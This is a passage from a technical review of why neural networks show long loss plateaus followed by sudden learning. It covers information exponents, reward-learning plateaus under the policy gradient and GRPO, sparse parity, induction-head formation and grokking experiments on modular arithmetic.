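The functions x³ and x³ − 3x look alike, but their entries in the table differ by a factor of thousands. With x³, the label tends to be large when x is large, and the average of x times the label is 3. Subtracting 3x makes that average exactly zero. This removes the only easy clue about the direction, so the learner has to rely on a subtler one.

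For k = 3, the growth law alone would suggest that the learner needs about N^(3/2) examples. But each example is noisy, and the accumulated noise can overwhelm an overlap as small as 1/√N. The learner has to take smaller steps to limit this noise, which raises the number of examples needed to about N².

Once the overlap is substantial, learning takes only about N more examples, whatever the exponent. When k is 2 or more, the search therefore uses almost all the data, and the share left for the final descent shrinks as N grows. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this with N = 3,000. From random starts, the runs used nearly all their examples to reach a noticeable overlap, and their paths varied visibly. When the runs started with an overlap of 0.5, they converged quickly, without a plateau, for both x² and x³ − 3x.

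Some flat stretches never end. If the labels follow x² − 1 and the learner tries to fit them with a straight line, every direction gives the same average loss, so the weights keep drifting without settling. This would look just like a long search, but more training would not help. With a different mismatch between the learner's function and the true one, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there.

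### What happens when the learner sees the same data again

The counts in the table apply to a particular way of learning. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that a second gradient step on the same batch of examples can do what a step on fresh examples can't. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, 15,000 examples per batch and labels given by x³ − 3x, two steps on one batch produced a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while training on fresh batches produced none over the plotted iterations.

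After the first step, the weights depend on every label y used in that step. When the network trains on the same example again, its output already depends on that example's y, so the second update contains powers of y as well as y itself. For y = x³ − 3x, the average of x times y is zero, but the average of x times y³ is 324. The second update therefore contains a linear signal that was missing from the first.

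The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that one can get by transforming the labels. For polynomials, it is 2 if the polynomial is even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x), and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). The function x³ − 3x has an information exponent of 3 but a generative exponent of 1, so the right transformation reduces the number of examples needed from about N² to about N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

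Repeating data doesn't guarantee this saving. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, found that if the learning rate of the first step on each batch is too small, the trace of the labels is too faint and the learner needs about as many examples as before. They also got a comparable saving for some functions without repeating data, by giving the two layers of a network very different learning rates.

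Even functions stay harder because every transformation of an even label is still even and so can't provide a linear clue. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies x², for which one pass needs about N ln N examples. In the paper's main setting, a learner that used the whole data set at every step did no better. The number of examples needed fell to about N only when the large values of x² were capped. At N = 3,000 this is a reduction by a factor of about 8, which is useful but much smaller than the reduction for x³ − 3x.

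*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) reports that, without such changes, ordinary one-pass training still needs roughly N^(k − 1) steps when k is above 2. It also notes that keeping the weights at a fixed length, a common simplification, can give an inaccurate picture of standard training in some settings. The information exponent is therefore better understood as a measure of how hard a target is for one kind of training than of its inherent difficulty.

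The search is probably easier in real data than in the model. Pixels and words are not independent normal variables, and a useful direction often stands out because the data vary a lot along it. An experimenter can test whether search causes a plateau by adding irrelevant inputs, which should lengthen the plateau by an amount that depends on the exponent. If the plateau doesn't get longer, or if starting with a large overlap doesn't shorten it, the hidden-direction model is the wrong explanation.

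### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, rare success also slows the start of learning. In a simple case, a model chooses between one right answer and one wrong answer. If z is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, the success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The idealised derivation below treats z as the only adjustable quantity, assumes very small steps and replaces random samples with exact averages.

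A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The plain policy gradient adjusts z to increase the average reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). So z grows at the rate p(1 − p), and multiplying by the effect of z on p gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method that samples several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the previous rate for z by this leaves √(p(1 − p)), so

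dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5.

Training on the correct answer increases ln p instead. The slope of ln p with respect to z is 1 − p, which gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

The plain policy gradient has two factors of p. The first arises because only successful attempts earn a reward, and the second because the function that converts logits into probabilities is very flat where p is near zero. Showing the model the correct answer removes only the first factor.

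| Method | Exponent q near zero | Time from p = 0.001 to one half | Time from one in a million to one half | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 2 | 1,013 | 1 million | 27 |
| Rewards divided by their spread | 1.5 | 63 | 2,000 | 11 |
| Training on the correct answer | 1 | 7.9 | 15 | 13 |

The time unit depends on the learning rate, which would normally be tuned separately for each method, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. With the plain policy gradient and a start of 0.001, the wait is almost forty times as long as the rise. With scaled rewards, it is about six times as long. With the correct answer available, the rise takes longer than the wait, so the curve has a slow start but no jump.

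### Groups in which every attempt fails

The middle row of the table makes GRPO look better than it is in practice, because real groups are finite. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward is zero and so is the group's average. Each attempt's difference from the average is therefore zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but practical programs avoid dividing by zero, and the differences remain zero after scaling. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, though other terms in the training objective may still change the weights. The reward also contributes nothing when every attempt in a group succeeds. The plain policy gradient is likewise zero for a batch of failures if each failure earns exactly zero reward.

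At p = 0.001, a group of 16 contains only failures 98.4% of the time. When a single success appears, its scaled reward is √(16 − 1), or about 3.9, however rare success is. Exact averages would have given it about 32. By the same derivation, the success rate grows at about 3.9p² while it is small, which is the plain policy gradient's law with a larger constant. The climb from 0.001 to one half then takes roughly 270 time units, compared with 63 in the idealised case. The exponent of 1.5 holds only when groups are large enough to contain several successes, which they usually aren't during a plateau.

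A model starts with a very low success rate on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. The slope of the average reward is then about a millionth of what it would be if the model could learn from each correct step. Huang, Wen and colleagues proved a more general result of this sort for a small transformer in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026). The transformer had to apply a list of operations, in sequence, to a starting state, and was rewarded only for the right final state. They fixed the part of the network that carries out each operation, so training only had to teach the network which operation to use next. Beyond a critical task length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small, but the network can still learn if it is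 supervised on the intermediate steps. They also analysed mixtures of easy and hard problems, in which a large gap in difficulty can bring the plateau back.

The two-answer model leaves out much of what a language model does. There are usually many wrong answers, and lowering the probability of one may raise the probability of another wrong answer instead of the right one. Training on one problem can also improve the success rate on another, which would end a plateau earlier than the formula suggests.

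The mathematical model makes precise predictions that can be tested. Under the plain policy gradient, 1/p should fall in an almost straight line during the plateau, by about one per time unit. A fall from 1,000 to 900 takes 100 time units, while p rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. Doubling the starting success rate should roughly halve the length of the plateau. If heavy sampling instead showed a nonzero success rate that stayed constant for hundreds of steps and then jumped, slow compounding of rare successes couldn't explain the curve, and researchers would have to look for a change elsewhere in the network.

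## Experiments on small networks: what changes during the plateau

Researchers have studied plateaus in the loss itself mainly in small networks, where they can repeat a run thousands of times. Most of these experiments use fresh random examples at every step, so the network can't memorise a training set.

Larger systems can show the same pattern. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes four runs that connected images to a language model with 14 billion parameters. The training loss fell slowly from about 0.95 to 0.80 over hundreds of steps. Once a run left this plateau, its loss reached 0.5 within about 50 steps.

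### Weights that grow while the loss is flat

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity, the even-or-odd task described earlier. Suppose the string is 0 1 1 0 1 0 and the relevant positions are 2, 3 and 6. They contain 1, 1 and 0, so the label is "even". Flipping the digit in position 6 would change the label, but flipping the digit in position 4 wouldn't.

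If the network relied on positions 2, 3 and 5, it would match the label half the time, the same as if it relied on three wrong positions. A string of 50 digits has 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and the network has to find the right one.

Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs on strings of up to 30 digits with two to four relevant positions. In every setting they tried, at least a fifth of the runs solved the task when the learning rate was suitable. With nearly all the designs, the error plateaued for a long time and then fell rapidly.

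Three findings suggest that the network is not searching blindly during the plateau, although a blind search would produce a similar curve because it makes no progress until it finds the answer. A blind search sometimes succeeds within its first few tries, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The waiting time also depended much more on the starting weights than on which random examples came afterwards. Finally, if the search were blind, a very wide network should amount to many searches at once and finish much sooner, but beyond a certain width, extra units hardly shortened the wait.

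The loss fell visibly only once the slowly growing weights on the relevant positions were larger than those on all the other positions. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau in a way they could distinguish from training on random labels.

The weights can grow in the right places because the gradient contains information that isn't visible in the loss. If the digits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the relevant digits. Suppose there are five digits, two of them relevant, and one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. If the loss measures how well the unit's output correlates with the label, the average first update is the learning rate times +3/16 for each relevant weight and −1/16 for each irrelevant one. A single unit can't compute the parity, but its first update already separates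 the relevant positions from the others.

This difference is harder to detect in longer strings. With k relevant digits out of n, the difference is about n^(−(k − 1)/2), so distinguishing it from noise takes around n^(k − 1) examples. For four relevant digits out of 50, that is about 125,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other relevant weights, much as in the deep linear networks of the previous section. They proved that when k is at least 3 and the strings are long, the network spends almost all its training time with an error above 49%.

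Two of the fifteen designs had no plateau. They used 100 or 1,000 units that raise their input to the k-th power, and their error fell steadily from the beginning. The task alone therefore can't explain the plateau in the other designs.

### Partial solutions, repeated outputs and early attention

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, chose a task with an easy part that a network could learn first, which parity lacks. The network reads 16 numbers from 1 to 16, then writes the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum that is 17 or more. If the input begins 5, 9, 14, 3, the correct output begins 5, 14, 6, 0.

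Gopalani and Hu used a transformer with one layer and one head. A head is a single attention operation with its own weights, and most transformers have several per layer. They left the softmax step out of attention in their main experiments because some researchers had previously attributed plateaus to it. The plateau still appeared, and it was longer when they put softmax back.

The network soon got the first output right, because that only requires copying. On the rest, it mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the one that followed, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Partial solutions also appeared in other tasks. A network learning to add numbers of up to four digits first learned whether the answer needed an extra leading 1. Another, learning to rearrange a list in a given order, first produced the right items in the wrong order.

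While the network was repeating its outputs, its hidden states at different output positions also became similar. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a transformer computes at each position and uses to choose the output. Gopalani and Hu compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity, excluding the first output, rose to about 0.95 early in training. The later layers then had almost the same input at every position, which would explain why they gave the same output.

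The hidden states became this similar only after the attention step. A likely reason is that attention had not yet learned which numbers to pick out, so every position received a similar mixture.

The repetition didn't come from the training data. In a version of the task with running totals, neighbouring numbers in the correct answer are never equal, but the network still used only a few different numbers early in training. When the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Transformers seem to learn repetitive outputs easily, so they produce them before they can do anything better.

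Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers needed for each output. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

They also found very similar hidden states early in the training of real language models. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the average similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This makes the effect less likely to be specific to tiny networks, but doesn't establish that it delays learning in large ones.

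### A network that changes its method

In the earlier study *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) had networks fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. In the simplest kind of table, every row is a multiple of the first, so if the first row is 2, 4 and the second is 3 followed by a gap, the missing number is 6. The main experiment used seven-by-seven tables in which each row was a mixture of two underlying patterns and about 30% of the entries were missing.

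In one experiment, researchers trained a four-layer version of BERT, a transformer designed to fill in hidden parts of its input, to fill in missing numbers. Until about step 15,000, it copied the visible entries and wrote values near zero in the gaps. Zero is the best guess for a network that can't use the other entries, since positive and negative values are equally common. The loss then dropped sharply as the network began to work out the missing values.

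Gopalani and colleagues replaced the gap marker with a number such as 0.44, and the early network wrote about 0.44 in the gaps, which confirmed that it was copying. They also replaced the network's attention with a plain average over all positions. This left the error on missing entries at 0.224 before the drop, but raised it from 0.013 to 0.218 after the drop. The sudden fall in loss therefore came with a switch from a method that didn't need attention to one that did.

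Part of what the new method required was in place before the drop. A transformer represents each input value and each position by a list of numbers called an embedding. The value embeddings were already close to their final arrangement before the drop, while the position embeddings became organised by column only afterwards. But copying also requires good value embeddings, so their early improvement may have had little to do with the timing of the drop.

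### Changing attention to see whether the plateau changes

A quantity that rises before the jump may cause it or may be a side effect of something else. Barak and colleagues point out that many progress measures are trivial. For example, when a program tries every answer on a list, even the number of steps so far helps predict when the search will end. To find out whether a component delays the jump, researchers have to speed it up, slow it down or put it in place in advance.

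Gopalani and Hu tested how changing attention affects the plateau. When they multiplied the attention on the relevant numbers by ten from the start, the loss fell sooner and the similarity of the hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. They also took the attention weights, and the embeddings these depend on, from a trained network and trained the remaining layers from scratch. There was then no significant plateau.

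Giving a network part of the solution should help with almost any task, so that last result means little without a comparison to other parts. When Gopalani and Hu installed finished embeddings or a finished MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) instead of finished attention weights, a substantial plateau remained. Slow learning of attention was therefore probably the main cause of the delay in this network, though Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn.

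The plateau may be partly due to the amount of input the network has to search. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to predict rows of coloured cells. Each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above, according to a rule the network has to infer. Longer rows gave longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Changing the number of rules or colours did not affect the plateau's length.

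Another of their tasks had 16 outputs, each the parity of three of the 16 input digits. The loss fell in steps, each of which came from learning one of the outputs. In one drop they examined, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the right digits. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a related sequence, in which heads first compete for the most important pattern and then specialise one after another.

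A network called MLP-Mixer learned the parity task about ten times as fast as the transformer. It learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of computing attention from the content. However, it did worse on the coloured cells, probably because it had to learn the same three-cell pattern separately at every position.

Installing a finished component doesn't always help. Gopalani and colleagues put the final attention weights into the step-4,000 version of their table-filling network, and the error on missing entries stayed at about 0.225. The weights probably couldn't produce the right attention because the position embeddings weren't ready. This experiment tested whether attention was the only part missing at step 4,000. Unlike in the number task, the researchers didn't train the network further after the transplant, so we don't know whether it would have shortened the rest of the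 plateau.

They also reset one component of the finished network at a time and retrained it with everything else fixed. There was no plateau for the MLPs or the embeddings of the values. There was one for attention, although the drop came earlier than in normal training. For the position embeddings, the drop came just before step 40,000, compared with about 15,000 when all the components learned together. Apparently, a component can take longer to learn when the rest of the network is already trained than when the rest is still learning.

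Baherwani and colleagues tried a similar transplant in Pythia, a family of language models with many copies saved during training. They took the attention patterns from the first copy that solved a problem and imposed them on the previous copy. Imposing the patterns of up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. But in a task such as repeating a sequence, a pattern that points to the token to be copied already provides much of the answer. The researchers also selected the heads by their effect on the same example. The result is good evidence that the earlier copy could already use the right attention pattern, but weaker evidence that attention was the only thing it still had to learn.

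### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. Two attention operations in different layers can then predict "Lovelace":

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Ada".
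2. This head copies information about "Ada" into the hidden state at "Lovelace", which now records both the token and its predecessor.
3. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer attends to the position whose recorded predecessor is also "Ada".
4. The later head copies "Lovelace" from that position to the output.

The earlier head is called a previous-token head, and the later one is the induction head. Neither can do the job alone, so they are a good test of whether a jump occurs when several parts must work together.

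In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two different characters with labels, then one of the characters again without its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to get the answer from the sequence. There were five possible labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, and it stayed there for a long time. Its accuracy then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

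### Installing parts of an induction head

To find out which parts of the network caused the plateau, Singh and colleagues fixed some parts at their correct behaviour from the first training step and trained the rest, a method they call clamping. They kept only one head active in the second layer for these tests.

| Parts fixed from the start | Parts left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
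| None | All | Plateau and drop, with the change taking about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token, matching and copying the label | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying the label | Plateau and a sharper drop, with the change taking about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth fall |
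| Copying the label | The first layer and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a progress measure for induction heads. When Singh and colleagues made this attention perfect from the start of training, the learning curve hardly changed. An induction head needs this attention pattern, but the pattern's slow growth alone didn't explain the plateau. Fixing the whole first layer, including the copying step, changed the curve much more.

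The loss fell smoothly, or nearly so, only when a single part was left to learn. One would expect this if the parts multiply one another's effects, as in the two-weight network of the previous section. Singh and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simple model with three multiplied components.

They then tested whether these parts could explain changes in the timing of the jump. More kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network, so two delays that look alike on the loss curve can have different causes.

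Another common test is to remove a head from a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in a small transformer with only attention layers, such experiments show that induction heads support in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without changing the weights. These experiments show what the heads do after training, but they can't show whether the plateau occurred because the heads had not yet formed.

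Removing heads one at a time can also make useful heads look unnecessary. In Singh and colleagues' full network, removing any single second-layer head had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%. Yet the strongest head alone could reach 98% accuracy, and the others together did about as well. When the researchers trained the network with only one of these heads active, each could learn the task, but the jump came later.

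*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found little sign in a language model that the jump came from a few special training examples arriving at the right time. The examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the 100-step window around when the heads emerged.

### The last part to form can still cause the delay

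Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which the parts form in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network sees N item-label pairs, then has to give the label for one of the items. Under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe everything the network learns, and only three make up the induction head. When they trained those three and kept the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so it didn't depend on changes in the other 16.

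They proved that, when only the three numbers can change and all start at zero, copying to the output forms first, then matching, and attention to the previous token last. This is almost the reverse of the order in which the finished network uses them. Copying can start early because untrained attention returns an average of everything in the sequence, which includes a little of the correct label, and even a faint copy of that label reduces the loss slightly.

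Matching takes longer because the untrained first layer passes on only a weak trace of the item before each label. The strength of this trace is proportional to 1/N, and the resulting gradient for matching is proportional to 1/N². Attention to the previous token forms last, but its earlier weakness is part of why matching is slow. A researcher who looked only at the order in which these form would probably miss this effect.

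The proof also assumes that the items, labels and positions have completely unrelated representations. The total wait then grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs should make the plateau about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues' simulations agreed with this.

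## Grokking experiments: right on the training examples long before new ones

Most of the small networks described so far trained on fresh examples, so whatever they hadn't learned showed up in the training loss. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. It soon gets all of them right, while its accuracy on examples outside the set stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy rises too. (Some researchers also use the word for late jumps in models trained by reward, with or without such a gap.)

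The plateau in sparse parity ends when the network starts making fewer errors on the training examples. A network that groks already makes almost no errors on them before it improves on new examples, so an explanation of grokking has to identify what keeps changing the weights.

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as a symbol that carried no information about size or order. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations and was tested on the rest.

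Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on equations outside the training set hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The most famous grokking curve therefore shows a very late improvement, but not a jump. The rise took several times as many steps as the flat stretch before it, and it looks abrupt in the published plot because the step axis is logarithmic.

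Accuracy does jump in other runs. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Accuracy on new examples typically rose from 16% to 97% in about 3,000 steps, and it reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the run.

A graded score doesn't remove the delay in the division run. The loss on new equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, and only then began to fall.

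The delay also depends on the amount of data. In a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on around 25–30% of the table of equations, training on one percentage point less lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training equations and new ones rose more or less together. The network failed on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

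### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Because angles repeat after a full turn, sums that reach 113 wrap back to 0.

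1. The embedding converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For the cosine, the formula is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
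4. The output layer adds up these values for several frequencies.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, nearly a full turn of 113. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

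To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the trigonometric method. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), two-layer networks without attention also learn trigonometric features for this task.

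The same technique provided two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, and it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, and it measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
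|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Forming the general circuit | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Removing the memorised answers | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

(An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation.)

The general circuit had therefore formed before accuracy on new examples jumped. The memorised part of the network probably produced confident wrong answers to new pairs, which outweighed the general circuit's correct answers until the memorised part weakened.

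These measures require the key frequencies, which researchers learn only by examining the finished network. Periodic structure in the embedding is a simpler sign of the trigonometric method, but it is unreliable. Mehendale and Chopra saw it increase in all seven of their transformers that memorised the data but did not generalise before training ended.

### A cheaper solution under weight decay

Weight decay is a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, so it can keep changing the network after the network has fitted the data. Higher logits for the correct answers still reduce the training loss slightly, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Training therefore favors a circuit that produces high logits with small weights.

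Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general circuit is more efficient in this sense but slower to learn, so the network memorises first and then gradually shifts to the general circuit. In their simplified simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

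Memorising each additional example requires larger weights, while a general rule covers it with no increase. Below some critical training set size, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general rule. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a grokked network would return to memorising if it continued training on a small enough part of the data. They called this ungrokking and then observed it. As they made the remaining training set smaller, final accuracy on new examples dropped sharply from high to nearly zero. The drop came at the same training set size whatever the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

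They also looked for runs that stopped at middling accuracy because the two circuits were about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly stopped there. These runs support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed them but didn't require them.

Weight decay also affects the length of the wait. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grok addition modulo 97 from 1,090 epochs to 83. From 210 runs, Verma estimated that networks mostly fail to generalise in the time allowed when weight decay is below 0.016, a threshold that probably depends on the time limit. A weight decay of 10 made all the attention heads identical, and learning collapsed. Of the 20 runs that continued to 20,000 epochs, 4 lost their accuracy after generalising.

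This account doesn't easily explain why grokking can occur without any weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their well-known division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions.

### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. If a network's weights barely move from their starting values w₀, its output is approximately

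f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the input and ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and training only changes how it combines them. Researchers call this lazy training, and call it rich training when the features themselves change.

Fixed random features may fit the training examples without capturing the pattern behind them. Kumar and colleagues studied a task in which the label is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise with fixed features, but only about D if it can adapt them. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. A lazy network with a few thousand examples can fit them early but generalises only later, when its features have aligned with the relevant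 direction.

If this account is right, anything that makes training lazier should lengthen the delay. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features stay almost fixed. Raising α lengthened the delay. Lowering it removed the delay, including in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In a network that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay, the total size of the weights grew during training, which is evidence against any theory in which grokking depends on that total shrinking.

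Large starting weights are another way to make training lazy. *Position* (2025) therefore treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, which can be fixed by using smaller starting weights or scaling up the targets. But late feature learning can't explain every case, because *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression, where the features never change.

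The weight-decay and feature-learning accounts are partly compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly reaches the lazy solution, then slowly drifts through solutions that fit the training data towards one with better features. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift. The ungrokking result still suggests that the size of the weights each circuit needs matters, since late feature learning alone doesn't obviously explain why a network would lose a good solution again.

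Mehendale and Chopra's experiments suggest that the importance of weight decay depends on the network and its loss. Their small network without attention, trained with squared error as the loss, reached 95% accuracy on new examples after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and 13,400 with weight decay of 0.1. Their transformers normally used weight decay of 1. When they lowered it to 0.1 or 0.3, all six runs memorised the training set but did not generalise within 25,000 steps. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

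### Escape from a trapped state

A network could also be stuck in a poor solution until random noise moves it away. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this idea in three-layer linear networks with 170 weights. Their loss included a penalty on the squared weights, which acts like weight decay.

The penalty creates a barrier that the networks have to cross. As in the deep linear networks described earlier, each component of the task has a strength λ in the network, which is the product of three weights. If the three weights are equal, each is the cube root of λ, so the penalty grows in proportion to λ^(2/3). When λ is small, the added penalty outweighs the reduction in error. With the penalty strength in the main experiment and a component whose correct strength is 0.8, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 reduces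 the error term by 0.0008 but adds 0.0016 to the penalty. A much larger λ would lower the total loss, but reaching it would require first increasing the loss, which gradient descent doesn't do. An ordinary saddle point has no such barrier, because the loss always decreases in at least one direction.

Training on small random batches makes the gradients noisy, and this noise can push a network over the barrier. The theory borrows a formula for chemical reactions, in which the noise acts as a temperature proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B. The average waiting time τ should then satisfy

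ln τ = constant + C × B/η,

where C depends on the height of the barrier. If doubling the batch size made the wait ten times as long, doubling it again would make it another hundred times as long.

Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate η over a tenfold range and found a close linear fit between ln τ and B/η (R² = 0.991). They kept the batch size B at 64, so the experiment didn't test whether τ depends on batch size as predicted.

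They also had to trap the networks deliberately, by first training them under a stronger penalty. Networks that started from random weights converged in about 10 epochs, while trapped ones took around 5,500. In another experiment, a trapped network trained on just 25 examples. Its error on new examples stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, much as in grokking. These experiments show that noise-driven escape can produce a grokking-like curve, but not why an ordinary network would get trapped.

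This account fits the standard modular arithmetic experiments less well. Nanda and colleagues calculated every gradient from the whole training set, which removes the noise from random batches, and their networks still grokked consistently. Mehendale and Chopra did the same. Batch noise therefore can't be necessary for grokking, though it may cause the delay in some networks.

### Finite-size tests for a phase transition

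In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is somewhat rounded, so a steep curve at one size isn't enough to identify a transition. Physicists therefore compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. At a true transition, the change should become sharper as the system grows, occur at nearly the same setting, and come with ever larger fluctuations.

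In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to modular addition. They used the modulus p as the system size and varied the share of the addition table used for training. They measured internal order as the logarithm of the ratio of variance in the five strongest directions of the hidden states to variance in all the others. This measure rises when a network replaces scattered representations with a few organised ones. Their first experiments covered 13 prime moduli and 10 training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination.

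The change did become sharper as p increased. Bi and colleagues then computed a ratio that describes the spread of the order measure, m, across seeds:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

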